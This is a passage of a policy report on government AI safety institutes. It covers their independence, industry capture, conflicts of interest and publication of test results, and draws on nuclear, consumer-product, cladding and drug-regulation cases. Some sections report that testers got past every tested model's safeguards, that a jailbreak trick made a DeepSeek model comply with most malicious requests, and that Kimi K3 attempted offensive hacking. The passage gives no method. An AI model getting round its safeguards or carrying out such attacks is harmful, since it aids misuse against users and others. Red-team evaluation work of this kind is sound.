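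There is a case for leaving the institute where it is. Its budget is about eight times that of the US centre, largely because successive ministers have wanted it to succeed, and a statutory body at arm's length might get less of their time and money. Legislation would also take time, and Parliament would have to define the institute's job while the technology was changing it. The current arrangement has worked reasonably well so far, but it hasn't been tested by a minister who disliked the results.

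### France moves its nuclear experts into the regulator

France has recently tried the kind of integration that the EPA says it wants. It used to have a nuclear safety authority, the ASN, which made decisions about reactors, and a separate institute, the IRSN, which did research and gave the ASN technical opinions. The National Assembly rejected the government's first attempt to merge them in 2023, but Parliament passed a merger law in April 2024, and the two became a single authority, the ASNR, on 1 January 2025.

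The government was planning new reactors and wanted quicker decisions, which it expected to get by having one organisation handle each case. Supporters also thought that a larger body could recruit specialists more easily. They had a point about political independence too, because the merger moved the scientists further from politicians. Several ministries had supervised the institute, whereas the authority's commissioners serve fixed terms and don't take instructions from ministers.

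Opponents, including the institute's unions, worried more about pressure from the authority. The authority could reject the old institute's opinion but couldn't easily rewrite it. In a merged body, a manager who needs a decision quickly can ask for a softer draft before anyone outside has seen the first one. Opponents also feared that the upheaval would take up time and drive away experienced staff just when both were needed for the new reactors.

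The law tries to address the first objection by requiring the authority's internal rules to set out how it will keep expert assessment separate from the preparation of decisions. The authority writes those rules itself, so the separation depends a lot on its good faith. Less than two years is also a short time in nuclear regulation. Routine cases won't reveal much, because the separation matters most when the experts think a reactor should shut down and the decision-makers would prefer to keep it running.

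France and the EPA both moved scientists closer to the people who use their work. French experts now work for commissioners whom a minister can't instruct, while the EPA's new science office is under an administrator whom the president can dismiss at any time. An AI safety institute could therefore join a regulator without losing its independence from ministers, provided that the regulator itself had some independence from them.

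### How companies gain influence

"Regulatory capture" usually means an industry taking control of its regulators. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter definition, which requires that industry influence on policymakers has caused a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Influence that leaves the public no worse off is therefore not capture, and some industry involvement is useful because companies know things that officials don't.

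Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews on American AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most didn't think companies had captured American policy by then, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Academics had earlier worried about the opposite, that established firms would encourage strict rules to keep out competitors.

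Wei and colleagues asked interviewees how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten, control of information in nine, and the industry's high status among policymakers and its influence on the media in seven each. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it oversees, was not among these six most common answers, although conflict-of-interest rules are mainly meant to control it.

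The interviews were about policy in general and are nearly three years old, but some of the answers apply well to the institutes. Control of information is the clearest example, because the developer is often the only one who can explain an institute's odd result. Volkswagen gave regulators plausible technical explanations for more than a year. Status could also matter. Government testers may defer to a famous laboratory because they admire its researchers, even if nobody has tried to influence them.

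Capture at an institute without regulatory powers would also be hard to recognise. A test that was too lenient on a developer wouldn't meet Wei and colleagues' definition until it affected policy. That could happen if ministers decided they didn't need a law because the institute seemed to have things under control.

### Hiring from the companies under test

The UK and US institutes have both recruited from AI companies, because few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models. Geoffrey Irving, who became the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the US institute, had led alignment research at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved the other way, joining Anthropic after leaving government in 2025.

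These moves aren't evidence of bias. An institute that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to understand what it was testing, and a former insider may be quicker to notice what a company has left out. Testers' future jobs are probably a greater risk than their past ones, because a tester who hopes to work at a leading developer in two years has a reason not to annoy it now.

Pay makes that risk worse. The UK institute has advertised senior technical posts at around £145,000, which is generous for the civil service and needed an allowance on top of normal pay. Leading developers can offer several times as much. Raising salaries further would help keep people, but no government is likely to match the companies' pay.

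Secondments can fill gaps more cheaply, but a secondee from a developer expects to return there and may still be on its payroll. The main American scheme for borrowing outside staff avoids this problem by covering universities, non-profits and other governments but not commercial companies.

The FDA has stricter rules on employees' finances than most agencies. American criminal law bars all federal officials, including the US centre's staff, from working on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. At the FDA, employees who must file financial disclosures also generally can't own shares in companies that earn a significant part of their revenue from products the agency regulates, whatever the employees' own work involves. Other FDA employees can have only small holdings. The rule is simple to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a particular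 shareholding might affect a decision.

A rule like that would be harder on AI specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid many of their staff partly in shares that they could sell only when the company allowed it. A strict ban could therefore exclude the people an institute most wants to hire, or force them to give up a large part of their savings. The usual alternative is recusal, in which staff stay out of work on a former employer. The FDA can manage this because another reviewer can take over. At an institute with a hundred or so technical staff, a researcher who had worked at two of the leading developers would be excluded from a large share of the most important tests.

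Rules on later employment are weaker. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on specific matters they handled personally, such as a contract or an application, but it doesn't stop them from joining the company. Britain requires some departing civil servants to ask permission before taking an outside job, for up to two years after they leave if they were among the most senior. A longer ban would remove some of the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also put off young researchers who see the institute as a few years' public service between jobs in industry.

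## What should be published, and who may hold it back?

Outsiders can't tell whether government scientists are independent unless they can see what the scientists found. Publication also gets evidence to people whom officials may not have had in mind, such as a buyer choosing between two products. But a test report can help criminals, reveal a trade secret or be wrong.

Older public laboratories have handled publication very differently. Developers who submit face recognition software to NIST agree before testing begins that the results will be published. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission usually has to consult a manufacturer before it publicly names a product. In Britain, researchers working for the government found in 2001 that a type of cladding burned violently, but the result was not published until long after it could have helped.

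### Named results from hidden photographs

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. A developer sends in a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. NIST runs it on its own machines, using photographs the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates alongside the developer's name.

This arrangement keeps a lot secret, but the public still learns how well each program works. The developer doesn't have to reveal its source code and can't adjust the software to suit the test. The people in the photographs, many of which come from police and immigration files, keep their privacy.

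The best-known result comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. They counted false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

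When comparing one photograph with another, as a passport gate does, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Among algorithms developed in the United States, false positive rates were highest for American Indians. False negatives varied much less between groups. Some algorithms developed in Asian countries didn't have the same gap between Asian and white faces, perhaps because of the photographs their developers trained them on.

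The names were important because the algorithms differed so much. A police force usually buys one algorithm, and it can't learn much about that one from an average over 189. Grother and his colleagues told owners of these systems to know their own algorithm, and the appendices let them look it up.

Entry to the programme is voluntary, and Amazon did not enter the 2019 study even though it was selling face recognition to police at the time. A developer can also submit a prototype that differs from the product it sells.

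In 2023 NIST split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation covers matching, and a separate programme covers related tasks such as estimating a person's age. NIST has also added regularly updated tables of demographic error rates, so buyers no longer have to rely on the 2019 figures.

NIST is now trying something similar with AI models. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see the questions beforehand, NIST could publish the scores of named models without revealing the questions.

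### The manufacturer's right to reply

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees thousands of kinds of household goods, from cots to treadmills. Section 6(b) of its founding law, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, restricts what it can say about a product if the public could readily identify the manufacturer.

The commission must first send the company a summary of what it plans to release, normally at least 15 days ahead, and give it a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act. If the commission decides to release the information over the company's objection, it must normally give another five days' notice, during which the company can ask a federal court to block the release.

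The rules are stricter for reports that companies must file about dangerous defects. The commission generally can't release these unless the company agrees, the two sides settle, the commission starts a formal case, or it finds that public health and safety require disclosure. The commission can also shorten the ordinary notice period if it makes a similar finding. If it publishes something inaccurate or misleading about a company, it must publish a retraction just as prominently.

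These rules also cover requests from the public. In 1974 consumer groups asked for accident reports on television sets, and the manufacturers sued to stop the release. The Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers in 1980, holding that the commission must follow section 6(b) even when it answers a freedom-of-information request.

Critics say the section delays and weakens warnings. Besides observing the fifteen-day period, staff have to check the information, answer objections and prepare for a possible lawsuit. Negotiating a joint announcement is often easier, but it gives the company influence over the wording and the date.

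Critics most often cite the case of the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies made by Fisher-Price. On 5 April 2019 the commission and the company issued a joint warning that mentioned ten deaths. Three days later *Consumer Reports*, an American consumer magazine, linked the product to at least 32. Its reporters could identify the product partly because the commission had accidentally sent them data with manufacturers' names left in. Without that mistake, parents might have waited much longer for the full number. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April.

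The argument for section 6(b) is fairness. A government warning can ruin a product within days, and a later correction rarely repairs the damage. Raw accident reports are also unreliable. A baby who died in a sleeper, for example, may have died of something else. Companies may also be more open with the commission if they know it won't immediately publish their internal reports.

In 2008 Congress created a faster way to publish some information, a public database of complaints (now at SaferProducts.gov) to which section 6(b) doesn't apply. The commission sends each complaint to the manufacturer and normally publishes it about ten working days later, along with the company's reply if the company wants one included. Fairness to companies remained a problem. In 2012 a federal judge stopped the commission from publishing a complaint because the evidence didn't connect the product to the harm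 described. The judge also sealed much of the case and hid the company's name, but an appeals court later ruled that this secrecy was excessive.

AI developers could make the same fairness argument. An institute might test a model with the wrong settings, or mistake a fault in its own software for a fault in the model. A short comment period would catch some of these errors. An open-ended period would be much worse for AI than for sleepers, because a developer could keep objecting until it had replaced the model.

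### The cladding test of 2001

In June 1999 a fire spread rapidly up the outside of Garnock Court, a block of flats in Irvine, Scotland, and killed a man. A House of Commons committee then recommended that cladding on tall blocks should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. The government paid the Building Research Establishment (BRE), Britain's best-known building laboratory, to test several kinds of cladding.

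In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran a large-scale fire test on panels made of two thin aluminium sheets with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The panels were rated Class 0 on the basis of small-scale tests, and official guidance accepted that rating for the outer surfaces of tall buildings. In BRE's test they "burned violently", according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024). Within minutes the flames were well above the top of the test rig, and BRE stopped the test early.

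BRE's researchers knew the result, and so did the department that had commissioned the work and was responsible for the guidance. The inquiry found that the government neither published the result nor changed the guidance to keep such panels off tall buildings. An architect who checked the official documents would still have read that Class 0 was good enough.

Panels with the same kind of core went onto Grenfell Tower in west London during a refurbishment that finished in 2016. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the cladding, and 72 people died. The inquiry found in 2019 that the panels were the main reason the flames spread so quickly.

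Publishing the test in 2001 would have given insurers, fire services and architects 16 years to act without waiting for the department. It might not have prevented the fire. Similar panels burned on towers in other countries before 2017, and the inquiry found that by 2016 the department was well aware of the danger and hadn't acted. The inquiry partly blamed a drive to cut regulation, which had led officials to delay or ignore matters of life and death.

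BRE's commercial position made things worse. It was a government laboratory from 1921 until ministers privatised it in 1997. After that it depended on contracts, some from the government and many from manufacturers who needed test reports to sell their products. The inquiry described its work on external walls as marred by unprofessional conduct, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour. It also found signs that BRE had tried to accommodate existing customers at the expense of public safety. Ministers were partly to blame too, because the department had sometimes limited the advice it asked BRE for.

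In 2014, BRE tested insulation for a commercial client, the manufacturer Celotex, which wanted to sell the product for use on tall buildings. According to the inquiry, Celotex put fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall with BRE's complicity. BRE then wrote a misleading report that left the boards out, and the insulation was later installed on Grenfell Tower. The problem in 2001 had been that an accurate result went unpublished.

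The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator issue product certificates that include all the supporting test results. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, including the failures. A buyer who sees only the passes can't tell how many times the product failed.

### What the British institute discloses

The UK institute decides case by case how much to say about a model. In May 2024 it published results for five models under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The public could already use all five, so the code names mainly protected the developers from comparison.

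The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research covering more than 30 systems. It was the institute's first public analysis of trends, and it included many numerical results. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Success rates on tests of whether a model could copy itself rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On open-ended biology questions, models had overtaken experts with doctorates, who scored 38%.

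The institute also explained how it got these numbers. For example, the biology and chemistry tests each had more than 280 questions, and the institute repeated each task ten times per model unless otherwise noted in a caption. It withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and admitted that it may generally underestimate models' full capabilities.

But the report wasn't meant to compare particular models or developers, and most of its results are aggregates. This is most frustrating in the section on safeguards. The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took far more work than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The report doesn't identify the two models, though a bank choosing a model for its customer service would want to know.

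Whether anonymity matters depends on what the report is for. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists public understanding, transparency and policy among its purposes. Anonymous trends are enough for most of these purposes, since a minister deciding whether to spend more on cyber defence needs to know how fast hacking ability is growing, not whose model is ahead. They are much less useful to customers and put little public pressure on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

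The UK government also says that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies decide how to release their models. Developers therefore learn things about their products that their customers don't, much as BRE's clients did. Unlike BRE, the institute shares its findings so that developers can fix the problems, and it has no test fees to lose.

In 2026 the institute was more willing to name the models in its reports. Its reports on Mythos Preview and on the August incidents are more useful than those that leave models unnamed, but the institute has published no rule for when it will write one. When a model has no such report, readers can't tell whether the institute found nothing wrong, found a problem and withheld it, or never tested the model.

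### What the US centre published before June 2026

The American institute used to name the models it tested, including American ones. In late 2024 it published joint reports with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. o1 solved 45% of one set of 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

Under the Trump administration the centre's most prominent public reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May.

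On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials responsible. The halt was to last until the administration had put into effect its new order on AI security, which gives much of the testing to national security agencies.

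The Standing also reports that the centre had published more than 40 evaluations by then. This seems to be a mistake, because NIST gave that figure for evaluations completed, not published. So even before the order, the public was seeing only part of the centre's work.

The halt wasn't complete. In July NIST's website carried a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive hacking, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China (Khanna (2026)). NIST has also published the centre's draft on measuring uplift. These were probably exceptions, since ABC News still reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

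If the exceptions cover Chinese models but not American ones, readers will learn where Chinese safeguards fail but hear nothing about similar failures in the products most Americans use. They might reasonably conclude that the American products are safer, and they might be right, but the published evidence wouldn't be enough to show it.

Even the work on Chinese models seems to have shrunk. In 2025 the White House told the centre to check them for Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites press reports that the centre's latest published evaluations leave the subject out.

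### Questions from Congress

The first complaint came from Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican Party. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office (2026)). Budd supported the administration's aim of protecting important computer systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that outside researchers build on the centre's findings, and that businesses can use its work on DeepSeek to avoid unsafe products.

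On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about the government's wider restrictions on new models (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked what standards the administration used, which officials made the decisions, and whether independent experts could take part in testing. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

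The senators also wanted companies to have some of the protections manufacturers get under section 6(b), such as notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and safeguards for confidential information. They asked about deadlines and appeals. Their main worry was that customers would turn to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when the government might restrict an American one. Secret standards can therefore be unfair to companies too.

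Khanna wrote ten days later to ask why the administration had blocked the centre's reports and why the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. He gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to answer.

A prompt reply seemed unlikely. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes a letter of 16 October in which Zoe Lofgren complained that the department hadn't formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covered the whole department, not just the AI centre. A letter from even a senior member of Congress doesn't legally oblige a department to produce anything. A committee can compel it with a subpoena, but that normally needs the majority party's support.

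### Sixty pages in court

A freedom-of-information request has more legal force, because a court can order the government to comply. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed one on 7 August about the voluntary federal framework for reviewing new models before release, and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the framework affects which companies can release products and who gets to use them, yet the public knows almost nothing about its contents or legal basis.

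At first the government seemed fairly cooperative. It had handed over 132 pages by mid-September, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He said the pages revealed the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the text of the framework and the legal authority for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the narrower request as an agreement between the two sides.

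On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. It supplied an index that describes each record without revealing it, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
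| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal or presidential deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal or presidential deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

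Some of these claims are stronger than others. The list of trusted partners comes from developers' confidential customer lists, and publishing it would show a foreign spy agency which companies hold an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. Governments also commonly keep legal advice on draft orders confidential.

Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft, so the government was already sharing some version with companies the framework applies to. American courts have also held that agencies can't use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide the rules they actually apply. The government may still win, because presidential communications have broader protection and judges tend to defer on national security. But it also says that no part of the seven pages can safely be released separately. That seems unlikely to be true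 of the name of the office a company should contact, or of how long a review takes.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

### How good is the security case?

Institutes need to keep some of their work secret. If an institute published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the institute would soon have to write new ones. A published method for getting past a model's safeguards would help criminals until the developer blocked it. In biology, even a detailed account of which steps a model got right might help someone build a weapon.

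The case for withholding overall scores is weaker. Nobody can learn how to carry out an attack from reading that a model completed three of ten simulated ones. The scores might help criminals find the most capable model or the one with the weakest safeguards, which is a real drawback, but criminals can also find this out by trying the models once they are on sale. If a model is open, anyone with enough computing power can run their own tests.

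A score published before a model's release can reveal the company's commercial plans and show foreign spies which model is worth stealing. These reasons for secrecy mostly disappear at launch, when the developer usually publishes flattering scores of its own. If the government's results stay secret after that, the developer's scores are often the main ones customers see.

Institutes that depend on developers' consent also have a reason to avoid embarrassing them, so it would help to agree on publication rules before testing starts. A company that has agreed in advance to have its results published under its name, as developers do in NIST's face recognition tests, has less reason to feel caught off guard by a bad result.

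Secrecy also does harm that is easy to miss. Other scientists can't find the mistakes in a report they can't read, and officials who receive it can quietly drop it, as they did with the cladding test.

### Delay, summaries and cleared reviewers

Computer security researchers have long handled dangerous findings by telling the software's maker before the public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports a flaw privately and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix it. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway.

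In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline runs out, without giving technical details. An AI institute could likewise announce that it had tested a model and when it would publish its report. Outsiders would then notice if the report never appeared. Ninety days is probably too long for a frontier model. Some weaknesses in AI models also have no complete fix, so the deadline would need an exception for attack methods that stay dangerous.

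An institute could also publish its methods without results. The UK institute does some of this with Inspect, and the US centre's draft on uplift is similar. Outside experts can then criticise the tests, and developers can run them on their own models. But customers can't learn from a good method alone whether a particular model is safe, and an institute that published only methods could hide every awkward finding. NIST's face recognition programme largely does the reverse, publishing named results while keeping test material hidden, which is better for buyers.

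For the most sensitive work, people with security clearance could read everything and publish a summary. Britain did this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010, cleared staff at a centre in Banbury examined the company's products for use in British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, so in 2014 the government set up a board to oversee it. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired the board.

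The board published a report every year. In 2019 it reported serious faults in how Huawei wrote its software and concluded that it could give only limited assurance that officials could manage the risks. It left out details that would have helped an attacker. Telecoms companies and members of Parliament could use the board's judgement without seeing the flaws.

The five senators' request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex follows the same idea. This arrangement works only if the cleared readers are free to disagree with the people who wrote the classified part. If the White House chose those readers, approved their summary and could block its publication, the public would have little more reason to trust the summary than a press release.

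## When did regulators act on government scientists' findings?

Many findings reach regulators without affecting their decisions. Researchers have tried to measure how much science informs American regulation by counting the studies that agencies cite and mapping how agencies reach decisions. This work gives a broad picture, but finding out whether a laboratory result changed a decision usually requires following one case from the laboratory onwards.

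### Counting citations

Since 1981, presidents have required federal agencies to justify any rule with an expected economic impact of $100 million or more. The agency writes a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out its evidence and the rule's likely effects, and a White House office reviews it. In *Public policy's bibliography*, Desmarais and Hird (2014) collected the scientific citations in 104 of these analyses from 2008 to 2012. Some agencies cited a lot of research and others very little. Agencies tended to cite the more prominent journals, which suggests they chose their sources with some care.

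*Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2015) used the same data to study 101 analyses of rules with large economic effects. A quarter of the analyses came from the EPA. Together they contained 1,234 citations to articles in scholarly journals, an average of about 12 per analysis. A few very long reference lists raised that average (the longest had 258), and the median was only three.

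That count seems low, and it misses much of what government scientists write. *What's the Evidence on Evidence-Based Policy?* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2015), a conference paper on a slightly larger set of analyses, put peer-reviewed science at about 20% of all citations. The rest included reports, laws and other regulations. The NRC's letter on crumbling fuel, for example, was an internal report and wouldn't have counted as peer-reviewed science. The journal count also doesn't separate government authors from academic ones, and it leaves out approvals and recalls of individual products.

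A citation also doesn't prove that the research influenced the rule, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. Officials may choose a policy first and look for supporting articles afterwards. The study's main result gives some reason to suspect this. Agencies cited more research when a rule attracted more public comments, when outside groups held more meetings about it at the White House office, and when the *Washington Post* had recently written more about the agency. Each extra meeting was associated with roughly one more citation. An agency has good reason to add references if it expects criticism and perhaps a lawsuit.

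But controversial rules may also have the biggest effects, and officials might study the evidence for those more carefully before deciding. Citation counts can't show which explanation is right. Part of the pattern may also arise because controversial rules have longer analyses. When Costa and colleagues adjusted for length, the link with public comments was no longer statistically significant, though the links with meetings and press coverage remained significant.

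Even a thorough analysis may have little effect on the rule it supports. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (2024) notes that many earlier assessments reached that conclusion, although scholars have found individual cases where economic analysis probably improved a major rule.

### Mapping decisions

*Science in Regulation* (Wagner 2013) examines procedures rather than references. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on how to make decisions. It covers five programmes at the EPA, the NRC and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects endangered species. For each programme, Wagner traced step by step how officials gathered studies, when outside experts reviewed them, and how the results informed a decision.

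Wagner found that agencies had become considerably better at this. Some explained clearly where the science ended and policy choices began, and some published the changes they had made after expert review. But agencies controlled only part of the process. White House reviewers, for example, could ask for changes to a rule. Wagner wanted agencies to explain every major change in plain language. Otherwise, an outsider who sees that a rule differs from the scientific advice can't tell who changed it or why. Wagner also wanted agencies to list important studies they had rejected, which citation counts would miss.

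One of Wagner's examples shows why it is hard to judge an agency's use of science from the outcome alone. The EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service drew very different conclusions from the same data about the danger of pesticides to endangered species. The wildlife agency has to give the species the benefit of the doubt, whereas pesticide law requires the EPA to weigh a product's risks against its benefits, so both could take the data seriously and still disagree.

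Wagner picked some programmes with good reputations and some with bad ones, so the study can't show how often agencies in general use science well. It also traces how evidence moved through an agency, but doesn't judge whether the agency interpreted it correctly, which Wagner thought a legal scholar would struggle to do. The study had some influence. In 2013 the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted a recommendation on openness in scientific decisions, according to its *Adoption of Recommendations*.

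### Heparin: a new test in five months

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. Hospitals have used it since the 1930s to prevent clots, including during surgery and kidney dialysis. In late 2007 and early 2008, some American patients who received it had severe allergic-type reactions, and several died. Baxter, a major supplier, recalled its heparin injections in February 2008.

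The contaminated heparin had passed the official tests set by the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a private organisation whose drug standards have legal force. The USP's strength test measured how well a sample slowed clotting, and the contaminant slowed clotting too.

FDA scientists, working with the Ronzoni Institute in Milan, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and MIT, identified the contaminant in the heparin as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) concludes that someone had probably added it on purpose to save money, though the full story may never be known.

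In March 2008 the FDA posted two screening tests on its website. One was nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses a strong magnet and radio waves to show how a molecule's hydrogen atoms are arranged. Heparin produces a known pattern of signals, and the contaminant adds its own signal. A laboratory with suitable equipment can detect contamination as low as 0.25% by weight. The other test, capillary electrophoresis, uses an electric field to pull molecules through a very thin tube. The contaminant separates from heparin because it carries more charge.

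At first the FDA could only ask companies to run these tests and report the results, within three days if positive. In June the USP added both methods to its heparin standards, according to PharmTech's *Inside USP*. On 7 July, about five months after Baxter's recall, the FDA announced that heparin sold under the standard had to meet the new requirements immediately, according to its *Information on Heparin* (2008). The agency relied on section 501(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which treats a drug as adulterated if it falls below the official standard.

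Regulators clearly used the laboratory work, although it didn't prompt the first recall. Baxter withdrew its products because patients were having reactions, before anyone had identified the contaminant. The tests could distinguish contaminated heparin from clean heparin, which mattered because hospitals couldn't manage without the drug and the recall had already caused severe shortages.

Work on the tests continued for years. Only a specialist can fully interpret heparin's magnetic resonance pattern, and people worried about relying on less experienced factory technicians. A USP panel designed a simpler version of the test, in which the technician looks for five groups of signals and checks that certain other regions are empty. Researchers tried it on 31 samples. The panel also replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography that was more convenient for factory laboratories and could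 detect contamination as low as 0.1%. In 2009 a new strength test replaced the old clotting test. It measures heparin's effect on two specific clotting proteins, which makes it harder for a different substance to pass.

Szajek and colleagues credit the new tests with ending the spike in adverse reactions. The tests surely helped, but so did the recall and closer attention to suppliers. The paper is also partly a self-assessment, because one of its co-authors, Janet Woodcock, ran the FDA's drug centre. The agency had failures to answer for, including approving the Chinese factory that supplied Baxter without inspecting it.

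### Ranitidine: a flawed test and a real problem

Ranitidine is a heartburn drug best known by the brand name Zantac. In a petition dated 9 September 2019, Valisure, an online pharmacy in Connecticut with its own laboratory, told the FDA that the drug contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people (Valisure, 2019). The laboratory had measured around three million nanograms in a tablet. The FDA's limit is 96 nanograms a day, which it doesn't expect to increase the risk of cancer even in someone who takes that amount daily for 70 years.

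The FDA warned the public that month, and some manufacturers began recalling their products. On 2 October the agency explained that Valisure's numbers were so high because its test heated the sample, which made ranitidine produce NDMA. The FDA was partly to blame, since it had published a heated test itself, though for certain blood pressure drugs.

FDA scientists had by then developed a test that didn't need high temperatures. It separates the chemicals in a liquid sample and identifies them by their mass. Using it, the FDA measured far less NDMA than Valisure had, but some samples were still over the limit. On 23 October the agency posted a second version that used more common equipment, so that more companies could run it. In December the FDA asked manufacturers to test every batch before selling it and to hold back any with more than 0.32 parts per million, which is exactly 96 nanograms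 in a daily dose of 300 milligrams.

On 2 January 2020, the FDA received a petition from Emery Pharma, a laboratory in California, asking it to have all ranitidine recalled. According to the agency's reply, FDA (2020), Emery's early results suggested that ranitidine itself broke down in heat and formed NDMA. If so, withdrawing bad batches and selling good ones might not solve the problem.

New FDA tests confirmed much of this. NDMA built up in some ranitidine products even at room temperature, and faster when they were warmer. A batch could therefore pass its test at the factory and exceed the limit after a few months in a hot warehouse or a bathroom cabinet. On 1 April 2020 the agency asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market (FDA, *All Ranitidine Products (Zantac)*, 2020). Woodcock said many samples had been acceptable. But the FDA couldn't know how long a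 particular packet had been stored, or at what temperature.

Valisure's test greatly exaggerated how much NDMA was in the tablets, but it also revealed the underlying problem, which was that heat could cause NDMA to form in the drug. In October the FDA treated this effect as a fault in the test. By April a milder version of it was the agency's main reason for asking for the drug's withdrawal. The agency's scientists might have missed the problem if they had only shown that the outside laboratory was wrong.

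The FDA acted more slowly than Health Canada, which asked companies to stop distributing ranitidine in September 2019, while it was still investigating. Americans could keep buying some brands for another six months. The FDA could reasonably answer that it had found only low levels of NDMA at first, and that suddenly stopping a drug might also harm patients. But similar heartburn drugs were available, and the FDA had found no NDMA in them, so an earlier pause would probably have done patients little harm.

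Valisure had also suggested that ranitidine turned into NDMA inside the body. The FDA tested this after the withdrawal, partly through a trial in 18 healthy volunteers. They took ranitidine or a placebo on different days while eating controlled diets, because food can also contain NDMA. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* reports that the trial found no evidence that the drug increased NDMA in their blood or urine. The trial was small, but laboratory work supported its result. Gao, Karfunkle and colleagues (2021), in *In Vitro Analysis of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Formation From Ranitidine*, put tablets in artificial stomach fluid with nitrite, which could in theory make the drug form NDMA. No NDMA formed, even with 50 times as much nitrite as the upper end of the normal range.

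These results removed one reason for concern, but not the concern about storage that led to the drug's withdrawal from the market. The FDA never withdrew its approvals of the drug. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, the agency may allow a version back on the market if the manufacturer can show that NDMA stays at a safe level over time.

### What helped in both drug cases

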